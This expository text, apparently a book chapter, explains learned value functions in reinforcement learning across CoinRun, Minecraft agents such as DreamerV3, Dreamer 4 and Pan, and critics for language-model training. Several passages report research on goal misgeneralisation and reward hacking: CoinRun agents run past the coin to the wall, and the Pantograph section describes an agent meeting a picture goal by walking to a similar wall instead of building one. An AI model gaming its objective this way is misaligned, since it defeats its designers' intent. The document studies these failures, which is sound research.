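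### Two value functions that fit the same data

Suppose that the coin gives a reward of 1, and consider two value functions for an agent that runs straight to its goal:

V_coin(s) = γ^(steps to the coin − 1)

V_end(s) = γ^(steps to the end − 1)

In training, the coin is always at the end, so the two functions are equal in every state the agent visits. Both satisfy the Bellman equation there, because each state's value is γ times the next state's, and the last step gives a reward of 1. More levels of the same kind can't show which function is right.

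If the coin is in the middle of a level, the agent may run past it and keep jumping against the end wall. With γ = 0.999, the discount factor Koch and colleagues used, V_end stays at about 1, so the TD error at each step is 0 + 0.999 × 1 − 1 = −0.001. The agent will never collect the coin, so the true value of its behaviour is 0 and the value error is 1, a thousand times the size of the TD error. As with the simulated robots, the TD error can be low even when the value error is large. The TD error becomes large only if the level times out and the program counts this as an ending without a reward.

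### What a CoinRun value function responds to

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined an agent that had trained for about two billion steps on ordinary levels and failed only about one in 200. They used attribution, a method that divides a network's output among the features it detects. Coins usually raised the agent's value estimate, while saws and enemies lowered it. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised the estimate from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network wrongly detected it as a coin.

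To check that these features mattered, Hilton and colleagues edited the network to remove its response to saws. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of a saw, up from 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed.

The value function therefore seemed to have learned that coins are good. But coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so their effects are hard to separate. Hilton and colleagues give an example in which the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. It could also add 2% for the wall and nothing for the coin. All three fit the training data but give different values to a coin in the middle of a level. In tests with moved coins, Hilton's published agent also ran past them to the end.

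Hilton and colleagues suggest that a network develops clear, general features only for things that vary enough in training. Agents trained on 100 levels completed 62–64% of new levels, while agents trained on 100,000 completed over 99%. The greater variety of levels made the agents more skilful, but they could not learn from it to follow the coin, because the coin's position relative to the end of the level never changed.

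### The critic and the policy learn different goals

Koch and colleagues trained their agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns a policy and a critic together. For each action, the program adds up the TD errors that follow, giving later ones less weight. If the total is positive, the action turned out better than the critic estimated, and training makes the policy more likely to choose it. After training, the policy chooses actions directly from the screen, without the critic or any search.

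The 2022 version of the paper tests the critic separately. On 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference.

The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. The reward was for the coin, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and the policy had learned to move right. The wrong values therefore don't directly explain the agent's behaviour in the test. Even a critic with correct values might have trained a policy that simply moves right.

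A planner that used this critic to score the last states of its search would behave differently. Suppose it has a correct model, looks 20 steps ahead and is standing at the wall, which the critic values at 1. If the coin is ten steps behind it, fetching the coin is worth 0.999⁹ = 0.991 and staying is worth 0.999²⁰ = 0.980, so it fetches the coin. If the coin is 30 steps away, no 20-step plan reaches it, and the planner stays at the wall however often it replans. The margin is small, and if the critic valued the wall at 1.02, the planner would stay there even with the coin ten steps away.

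*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) reports a similar problem in Atari games. In a 2018 experiment, agents trained on a learned reward function that also rewarded states likely to lead to real rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned function kept rewarding it there.

Some planners propose their own targets and then plan how to reach them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a separate evaluator can reduce goal misgeneralization in such planners by rejecting bad targets. This would presumably not help if the evaluator had also learned to value the wall instead of the coin.

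### Is this just a failure to generalise?

A sceptic could call this an ordinary failure to generalise, because nothing in training showed the agent that the coin mattered more than the end of the level. Koch and colleagues accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to learn this. But they argue that realistic tasks are full of such coincidences, and that the problem is hard because the goals are difficult to tell apart.

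Shah and colleagues agree that goal misgeneralisation is a kind of generalisation failure, but they single it out because an agent that keeps its skills can do more damage than one that breaks down. They tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the partner capably and scored far worse than an agent acting at random, although it could observe the penalties.

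The distinction requires a way to tell whether an agent has a goal. The 2022 version of Koch and colleagues' paper compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent pursues some goal, or that it reacts to its surroundings by fixed rules. For artificial paths in a grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that imitated a loss of skill. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the 2022 definition requires the agent to receive low reward but doesn't formally define "low".

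### Asking for help and choosing between goals

An agent could ask for help in unfamiliar situations. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it was uncertain which action to take. This improved its results, but the agent mostly asked for help at the end wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

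To see what the agent's network had learned about the coin, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges. These features apparently contained little or no information about the coin. Hilton's network did detect coins, so the result may depend on the network and how long it trains.

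Armstrong and colleagues' proprietary method, ACE, uses images from the new levels but no rewards. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin, and a person chose between them. After 100,000 more steps of training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The original training took 2,000 times as many steps, which suggests the agent already had most of the skills it needed. The better agent still missed the coin in over a quarter of levels, although the paper's subtitle is "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation".

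### Searching for the levels that separate the goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why including a few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one may not be enough to correct an agent. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the two goals require different behaviour in only a share α of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most α on average. With α = 0.001, its average return is within 0.001 of the best possible, so training may never correct it.

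Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed training the agent on levels where its regret is high. Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return, and a second program, the adversary, searches for these levels. They proved that if the agent's regret against a perfect adversary is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the available levels. They assumed that the available levels include some that separate the goals and that the reward is correct in those levels.

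The experiments used three small mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels separated the two goals in the corner and keys-and-chests mazes, and 1% in the dish maze. Training with an adversary reduced the share needed in the corner maze to 1%. The best adversary could edit levels and had access to the highest possible return in each. It prevented the failure in all three mazes even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals.

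In practice, the adversary has to estimate the highest possible return, for example from the best return so far. In keys and chests, this made training with the level-editing adversary work worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely achieved high returns by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated regret there.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Most of the agents were trained on one goal and then on another. After training, every agent was given a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs.

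Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. If each object gets one score per agent, the scores correctly predict which object the agent will choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Koch and colleagues found with the star and the gem, so the preference must depend on the details of the objects or the training.

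The agent often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also built a simple model that represents an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how each stage of training changes them. It accurately predicted the agent's choices, including for kinds of training sequence that they had not used to fit it.

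## Minecraft: planning where the world is too large to model

CoinRun can generate any number of levels, but they are all short and have the same task. Every new game of Minecraft starts in a randomly generated world of practically unlimited size, made of metre-wide blocks that the player can break, collect and place. Players choose their own tasks, so no training set can cover everything an agent might have to do.

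### What makes a world open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the viewpoint of an observer. The observer watches a system produce one thing after another, such as game levels or strategies, and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended if the series is both novel and learnable:

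- **Novel.** For every item T still to come, there is a later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However much the observer has seen, there is always something harder to predict further ahead.
- **Learnable.** If t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more items always improves the prediction.

A television that shows random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned the noise's distribution, but one that keeps switching to unrelated random channels cannot be learned, because the earlier channels do not help predict the next one.

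A system can also be open-ended for only a while. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained on a pool of 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities kept surprising human observers for about a month of training, then began to level off. Minecraft's terrain generator alone would presumably also stop being novel to an observer who had learned its rules. Players add further novelty because whatever they build makes more projects possible.

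In most experiments, the task is to obtain a diamond. The player has to chop wood, make planks and sticks, build a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a stone pickaxe, smelt iron in a furnace for an iron one, and then find a diamond deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

### What the screen leaves out

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that whether a state contains enough information to choose the right action depends on how the designer represents the problem. A Minecraft screen alone does not contain enough, because it shows what is in front of the player but not the cave behind. Two identical views of a stone wall may require different actions.

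If a Minecraft agent treats the screen as the state, the rules of the game seem to change, because the same action can have different results in places that look identical. For example, walking through a gap between two trees might lead to a village one time and over a cliff the next. Cai, Wang and Ma (2023) identify this as one of the two main difficulties in training agents to pursue goals in Minecraft, in *Open-world Multi-task Control Through Goal-aware Representation Learning And Adaptive Horizon Prediction*.

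The mathematical name for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent can make the recursion valid again by using a belief b as its state. A belief assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The belief contains everything that past observations reveal about the future, so it obeys a Bellman equation of its own:

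V*(b) = max over a of { R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V*(b′) }.

Suppose a diamond worth 10 is equally likely to be behind the left wall or the right one, and the agent has time to dig through only one. Digging at once has an expected value of 5. The agent can instead start with a test that reduces its reward by 1 and points to the correct wall 80% of the time. After the test, it believes with 80% probability that the diamond is behind the indicated wall, so digging there is worth 8 and the whole plan is worth 7. The gain of 2 comes entirely from the change in the agent's belief, even though the screen may look the same before and after the test.

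Exact planning with beliefs is rarely practical. With 1,000 possible states, a belief consists of 999 independent, continuous numbers. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that working out how well a plan can do in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, even over a limited number of steps, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

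In practice, programs instead use a learned memory, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from past observations and actions, like MuZero's hidden state. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) studies a similar substitution in theory, in which a neural network learns a value function for "superstates" that stand in for the unobserved states.

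If the memory leaves out something important, the values will be wrong as well as the actions. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a simple control problem in which the critic receives only one quantity, v. Once the system has settled, the average E[v²] is the same before and after each step. If Δ is the change in v during a step, it follows that 2E[vΔ] + E[Δ²] = 0. The hidden part of the system puts back, on average, exactly as much motion as the controller removes. In the critic's data, v therefore persists, with almost no sign of the controller's effort or of the hidden cause. The critic can fit this data only by distorting the shape of its value function.

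### One world, many value functions

A Bellman equation defines V* for one reward. A log is valuable to an agent building a wooden floor but not to one looking for a village, so an agent with changing tasks has no single V* to converge to.

An agent can instead learn a value V*(s, g) for every state s and goal g. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) uses a family of Bellman equations, one for each goal. Each equation has exactly one solution, and repeated backups converge to it as usual. Learning these values is hard because there is no end to the possible goals, so the learned value function has to generalise to goals that never occurred in training.

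Transition probabilities don't depend on the goal. Chopping down a tree works the same way whatever the wood is for. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025), an agent faces a series of tasks with different rewards in one world, and it plans for each task with a single model that it keeps improving. Because models can be reused across goals in this way, they have an advantage over values in an open-ended environment, although model errors still compound over long plans.

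### An agent smaller than its world

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their claim that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true as computers improve. An agent that cannot store the whole solution has to keep adjusting an approximate one to its current situation.

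Suppose an agent can store only one number, its estimate of how much ore it will find per step. It walks through regions that each take 1,000 steps to cross and that alternately yield 10 and 0 ore per step. The best fixed estimate is 5, which is always wrong by 5. If the agent instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, its error after a change of region falls from 10 to below 1 within 22 steps and averages about 0.1 over the region. An agent that never stops learning is therefore about 50 times as accurate here as one that has converged.

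*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in the same year. They argue that large networks trained on different data are converging on the same representation of reality. If this convergence continues, one sufficiently good model of the world might work for every task, and an agent trained inside it could act in the real world without further learning.

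The big world hypothesis is about the sizes of actual agents and worlds, so a bigger computer could in principle refute it in any given case. Other researchers have looked for a reason why an agent must always be smaller than its world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent inside its environment cannot hold an exact model of it, because that model would have to include the agent itself in full detail.

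*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) turns this into a theorem about environments that can run any computation and follow the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns on or off depending on its eight neighbours. A finite patch of such a grid can act as an agent, and the paper proves that this agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states, however large the patch is.

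They also show that any agent that stops learning is suboptimal, but this result depends on their choice of objective. That objective, interactivity, rewards behaviour that keeps getting more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past experience, so an agent whose behaviour stops changing scores badly by definition. In their tests, ordinary deep networks had trouble sustaining interactivity, whereas networks without nonlinear steps did better as they got larger.

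A Minecraft agent's network runs outside the game, so the agent is not embedded in this sense. The game's rules fit on a home computer, but they can produce too many situations for an agent to model.

### Does continual learning need other foundations?

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that four customs of the field work against agents that go on learning:

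- Researchers describe the world as a Markov decision process, usually with the added assumption that the agent can always get back to earlier states.
- They aim for a finished product, such as an optimal policy or value function.
- They measure success by the expected sum of rewards.
- They test agents on tasks that restart again and again.

These conventions support one another. An optimal policy needs a Markov decision process in which it can exist, and averaging returns requires a world that restarts, which the real world does not do. *Position* (2026) similarly objects that once a deployed program has converged to the fixed point of the Bellman equation, the theory gives it nothing more to learn.

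Bowling and Elelimy propose describing the world by a history process, which gives the probability of each observation after any sequence of past actions and observations. They propose judging an agent by hindsight rationality. This compares the return the agent can expect from each moment of its life onward with the return it could expect if it changed its policy in some systematic way, such as always using one fixed policy. The average difference is the agent's regret for not having made that change, and it should shrink to zero.

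Suppose an agent expects returns of 3, 5, 2 and 6 at four moments, and a policy of staying close to home would have given 5, 4, 4 and 5 from the same starting points. The differences are 2, −1, 2 and −1, so the agent's average regret for not staying close to home is 0.5.

This measure doesn't require the world to restart, but it can understate the harm of an irreversible mistake. If the agent falls into a pit that no policy can escape, every alternative from then on is worth as little as its own behaviour, and its average regret approaches zero. Bowling and Elelimy accept that the measure cannot rank agents, because two agents end up in different situations.

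A defender of the traditional view can reply that Bellman's recursion remains valid if the state is rich enough. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for decision-makers whose preferences depend on the past. If the state summarises whatever part of the past affects the preferences or the available choices, the optimal values satisfy a Bellman recursion, and some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. The complete history could serve as the state, so the world does not have to be simple.

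The reply is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help an agent learn. If the state is the complete history, no state occurs twice, so the agent has no repeated results to average and no use for a table of past results. It has to treat some histories as alike, and then the guarantee holds only if they are alike in every way that matters. Bowling and Elelimy anticipated part of this reply, writing that POMDPs would not resolve all their concerns because they object to the assumptions about the environment that accompany such formalisms.

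Part of the dispute is also about words. The agent with one stored number never stops learning, but if that number counts as part of its state, the agent follows a fixed rule. Bowling and Elelimy also formally define an agent as a fixed rule from histories to actions, and only the policy inside it changes. Bellman's equation can describe the best rule of this kind, but it doesn't determine which approximation a small agent should use.

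### DreamerV3: short imagined futures and twelve milestones

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe DreamerV3, a DeepMind program that found diamonds without any human examples. It repeats four steps:

1. The policy network plays the real game, without any search, and the program stores what happens.
2. A world model trains on the stored play. It condenses past screens and actions into a memory state, then learns to predict the next memory state, the reward and whether the episode continues.
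3. Starting from stored situations, the policy network plays on for 16 steps inside the world model.
4. The critic learns from the imagined returns. The policy network learns to prefer actions that led to higher returns than the critic had estimated.

The critic's target for a state s followed by s′ mixes short and long n-step targets:

target(s) = r + γ[(1 − λ)V(s′) + λ · target(s′)],

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the last imagined state simply takes the critic's estimate. If r = 0, V(s′) = 2, the target for s′ is 3, λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.997, the target for s is 0.997 × (0.1 + 2.85) = 2.94.

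Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so an imagined future of 16 steps lasts only 0.8 seconds. With γ = 0.997, the critic's estimate at the end of it keeps 95% of its weight. As with TD-MPC2's short plans, the estimated value of almost everything that happens later comes from the critic.

Rewards 20 minutes away also have almost no effect on the critic's estimates. A reward one minute away counts for 2.7% of its size, and one 20 minutes (24,000 steps) away counts for less than 10⁻³¹. The agent therefore needs rewards along the way. In each episode, it receives a reward of 1 the first time it obtains each of 12 items, from the log to the diamond. It also receives 0.01 for every heart of health it gains and loses 0.01 for every heart it loses.

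Each item earns a reward only once, so the reward depends on the past. Hafner and colleagues therefore include in the network's input the maximum number of each item the agent has held so far, which shows which milestones it has reached. This is the same fix as adding a running total to the state.

The agent had ten training runs of 100 million steps each. At 20 steps a second, each run is about 58 days of play, although the paper gives about 100 days. Every run found diamonds. Three earlier methods also trained for the paper, PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow, got no further than the iron pickaxe. Each of the agent's runs took nine days on one graphics processor. VPT, an earlier OpenAI program that started by imitating people, used 720 processors for nine days.

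DreamerV3's task was easier than VPT's. DreamerV3 chose among 25 actions, including single commands for crafting, while VPT had to craft items with the mouse. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster. Breaking wood normally requires holding a button for up to 400 steps, and an agent choosing among 25 actions at random would hold it for 400 steps with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

Unlike MuZero's model, DreamerV3's world model also learns to reconstruct the screen. In tests on 14 other tasks, the agent's performance depended mainly on this training signal and less on predicting rewards and values. Screens contain much more information than rare rewards do, so a model can learn a lot about the world before the agent has achieved anything.

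### Dreamer 4: learning from recorded play

DreamerV3 had to train in the game itself, and training in the real environment is often impractical for robots. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained a successor, Dreamer 4, entirely offline, using 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players that included every mouse movement and key press.

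The world model first learns to predict the video. The program then trains a policy to imitate the players and a reward model to recognise when they have completed one of 20 tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe. Finally, it trains the policy further inside the world model, using a value function to estimate rewards beyond the imagined segment. A penalty keeps the policy close to the earlier version that imitates the players, as in many offline methods for robots.

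After the first stage, half the training segments show a player completing a task, and the policy imitates only these. The world model trains only on the other half, a random sample of all the gameplay, because otherwise it would predict success too often.

Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 new worlds for an hour each, with normal block breaking and mouse-driven crafting. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. VPT's best policy without practice in the game had learned from 270,000 hours of video, but it rarely got further than sticks, which it made in 53% of its games. A policy built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

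Hafner and colleagues also tested the policy trained only by imitation, to measure what practice added. Practice inside the world model raised the success rates, most of all for the hardest items, and the agent reached them sooner. Learned values thus improved on the human examples, but training began with imitation. People also supplied the long-range plan, as a fixed sequence of prompts for which item to get next.

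Dreamer 4's world model is more accurate than its predecessors. A person completed 14 of 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures that the player had not built. Items in the inventory still sometimes change. The model's memory also covers only 9.6 seconds, so it cannot reconstruct a tunnel after the player has walked away from it for ten seconds.

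Recorded actions are expensive to collect, but the model needed few of them. When Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but only 100 hours of actions, it predicted the effects of actions 85% to 100% as well as it did with all the actions, depending on the measure.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) tries to avoid hand-made rewards and recorded expert actions. A video model generates a video of what an expert would do next, and the agent learns from its own attempts which actions produce such a video. As the agent follows the videos more closely, it gets further in the game and learns from what it finds there. The method still needs a video model with expert-level knowledge of the game.

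### Goals given as pictures

The start-up Pantograph trains a value function for any goal that a picture can show. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan, a four-billion-parameter model. Alex, one of the company's founders, wrote in a forum thread that Pan learned from about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video.

The videos contain no rewards, so the program uses a later frame of each video as the goal for the earlier part. This method, called hindsight relabelling, works because the video shows how to reach that frame, whatever the player was trying to do. The value function estimates roughly how likely the player is to reach the goal frame. A beginner and an expert have different chances from the same position, so the model has to infer the player's skill from the video. A second output predicts the next frame for a player pursuing the goal. Neither output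 requires a record of which keys the player pressed. The model then learns to play from a smaller dataset that includes actions.

Pan can follow goals it wasn't specifically trained on. Pantograph gives it goals as pictures, such as a filled gap in a village wall, a small tower, or a harvested and replanted field. Pan also fights monsters and crosses obstacle courses. Alex described it as much less consistent than the scripted characters in ordinary games, but able to do many more things.

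Pantograph devotes part of its results to reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing what the designer wanted. A goal given as a picture is easy to hack. If the picture shows a finished stone wall from close up, an agent could walk to a similar wall elsewhere instead of building one. The value function could be perfectly accurate and still assign the walk a higher value, because the agent's view would match the picture.

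Goals taken from the past can also mix up skill and luck. Gravel in Minecraft sometimes drops a piece of flint. In every video where the goal frame includes the flint, the gravel dropped it, so a model that predicts the next frame from the goal may predict flint whenever the goal includes it. The agent can't guarantee flint by digging the same way.

The three agents depend on values, human data and designed rewards to different degrees:

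| | Learned values | Human data | Hand-made reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Cover everything after the first 0.8 seconds | None | 1 for each of 12 milestones |
| Dreamer 4 | Improve a policy learned by imitation | 2,541 hours of play with actions | 20 tasks, with a fixed order for the diamond |
| Pan | Estimate the chance of reaching a pictured goal | About 500,000 hours of video, plus a smaller set with actions | None, but a person chooses the picture |

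None of these agents shows that learned values alone are enough for a 20-minute task. In both Dreamer experiments, people divided the route to the diamond into short stages.

*LiveCraft* (2026) tests how well agents can play from screenshots alone while the game keeps running. A separate program checks their progress in the game's internal data, which the agents cannot see. Even with more time to think, the agents still had trouble seeing the scene correctly, controlling the character and remembering what had happened earlier. Seeing and remembering are both part of working out the current state, which the agent must get right before any value estimate can help.

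### Changing one action and keeping the luck

An agent may be able to learn what its own actions change even if it can't model the rest of the world. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with counterfactual world models. An ordinary model predicts what happens after an action. A counterfactual model also receives a record of what happened and predicts how it would have differed if the agent had acted otherwise and everything else had stayed the same.

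One experiment has K agents that share a cost. Each agent i sees a number cᵢ and picks a number aᵢ, and the total cost is the sum of the (cᵢ − aᵢ)². Suppose an agent sees 6 and picks 3, and the total cost is 50. Its own part is 9, so the others contributed 41. If it had picked 5, its part would have been 1 and the total 42. The agent can work this out without knowing anything about the others.

An ordinary model would have to simulate the other agents from scratch. It might predict a total of 30 or 80, and that variation would hide the improvement of 8.

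Kim and colleagues' training method, REINFORCE Look Back, compares the actual return with the returns of several counterfactual futures. The comparison is correct on average if the counterfactual model is exact. It is also less noisy than a comparison with independently imagined futures if luck affects returns enough. With four futures per comparison, it is enough for the spread in returns due to luck alone to be at least 3.8 times the spread in how luck alters the effect of an action.

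Training a counterfactual model directly requires pairs of outcomes with different actions but the same chance events, which usually means using a simulator. Kim and colleagues avoided this requirement for Chrome's dinosaur game, in which a running dinosaur dodges cacti and birds. They trained an ordinary model that turns random noise into the next frame. For each real frame, they worked out which noise would have produced it, then ran the model again with that noise and a different action. The obstacles in the imagined frames differed from the real ones about a quarter as much as those in the ordinary model's predictions did.

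Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with the ordinary model. The 7.9% figure varied by about 14 percentage points between the 15 training runs, so a few failed runs probably account for much of the difference, and the main gain was in reliability. This approach still required an ordinary model of the whole game, and the game is tiny compared with Minecraft.

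Another paper from the same month, *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), proves that a model trained only on what happened cannot answer such "what if" questions on its own, whatever its size. Suppose a monster appears half the time when the player digs and half the time when the player waits. A hidden factor might determine whether the monster appears regardless of what the player does, or it might determine which of the two actions brings the monster. Both explanations fit the same records, but after a dig without a monster, the first implies that waiting would also have been safe, while the second implies that waiting would have brought the monster.

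The two results are compatible. Kim and colleagues proved that any explanation that fits the true probabilities gives the right average for training a policy, even if it is wrong about a particular event. An agent needs a further assumption to tell whether it made a mistake or had bad luck on one occasion.

*Counterfactual World Models* assumes that actions and outside disturbances have separate effects that add together. It estimates what a different action would have led to by taking the observed outcome and adding the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions. If a boat steers straight and a current carries it 3 metres east, and the model predicts 0 for steering straight and 2 metres west for steering left, then steering left would have taken the boat about 1 metre east. On four simulators, this method raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from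 38–46% to 86–96%, without retraining the models. The estimates are accurate for short steps but can fail where a small difference has an abrupt effect, such as when a Minecraft player is at the edge of a pool of lava.

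## Language models: estimating the value of a partial solution

A Minecraft agent has to guess what lies behind a wall and learn what its actions do. A language model solving a mathematics problem has neither difficulty, because its state is the text so far and each action simply adds to that text. But training it efficiently still requires an estimate of how much a partial solution is worth, and researchers disagree about whether a learned critic can provide one.

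### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual description, the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. The language model is the policy, since it gives a probability for every possible next token.

For problems with a checkable answer, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. All earlier rewards are 0, and there is usually no discounting. The value V(s) is then the probability that the language model will reach the right answer if it continues from the text s. The advantage of a step is how much better it is than the policy's average, which here is just the change in value:

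A = V(text after the step) − V(text before the step).

Suppose a language model has a 40% chance of solving a problem. It writes down a helpful substitution, which raises the chance to 90%. It then restates the problem, which leaves the chance at 90%. Finally, it gets a sign wrong, which lowers the chance to 5%. The advantages of these three steps are 0.5, 0 and −0.85. A critic can produce the last number only if it detects the wrong sign, which takes much of the skill needed to solve the problem. It has to learn this from a single reward at the end of a text that may be thousands of tokens long, and it almost never sees the same text twice.

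### Critics that barely rank the next step

PPO, the method behind the CoinRun agent, is also a common way to train language models. Its critic is usually a second network about the same size as the language model. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate such critics are. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on MATH, a collection of competition problems. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the language model continue it 256 times and counted the correct answers.

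The critic often rated hopeless texts as promising and vice versa. The share of its estimates within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65% during training. In another test, the language model proposed five next steps from the same text, and the researchers checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest estimate. For most of training, it did so about 20% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing.

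The critic's explained variance, a standard measure of how well its estimates account for differences in results, did not reveal the problem. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic, possibly because problems differ greatly in difficulty. A critic that gives 0.9 to every partial solution to an easy problem and 0.1 to every partial solution to a hard one explains most of the variation in results, but it cannot help choose between two steps of the same solution.

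The errors also grew towards the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory there, while later steps are more varied.

VinePPO estimates the value of a partial solution without a critic. It feeds the text up to a given step back to the language model, samples K continuations (nine by default) and averages their results. If three of nine continuations succeed when started just before a step, and six of nine succeed when started just after it, the step's advantage is 6/9 − 3/9 = 0.33. VinePPO assigns this advantage to every token in the step. This kind of Monte Carlo learning is practical for text because a program can restart from any point in it, which isn't possible with a physical event such as a real robot's fall.

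With nine continuations, the typical error is 17 percentage points when the true chance of success is 50%. But most of VinePPO's estimates were accurate, because continuations almost always agree when success or failure is nearly certain. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO on two sets of problems and with two language models. With DeepSeekMath, each update took up to twice as long as in PPO, but VinePPO matched PPO's best result in about two-thirds of the time. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so better estimates caused the gain.

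The number of extra tokens rises steeply with the length of the solution. For a solution of 100 steps with 100 tokens each, generating nine continuations from every step would add about 4.5 million tokens to the original 10,000. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) adds that feeding a text back to a language model can give slightly different results from resuming the original computation, so the averages are correct only for texts that are continued by feeding them back.

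### GRPO: comparing whole attempts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not estimate values within a solution at all. The language model attempts each problem several times, and the program compares the scores:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the language model learns nothing from the problem.

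The average score is a Monte Carlo estimate of only the prompt's value. GRPO therefore saves the memory and computation that a critic needs, but it doesn't separate good steps from bad ones in the same attempt. The attempt with the helpful substitution and the wrong sign fails, so both steps get −0.58. As *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out, the choice of a lemma may matter much more to a proof than words needed only for grammar, yet GRPO weights them equally.

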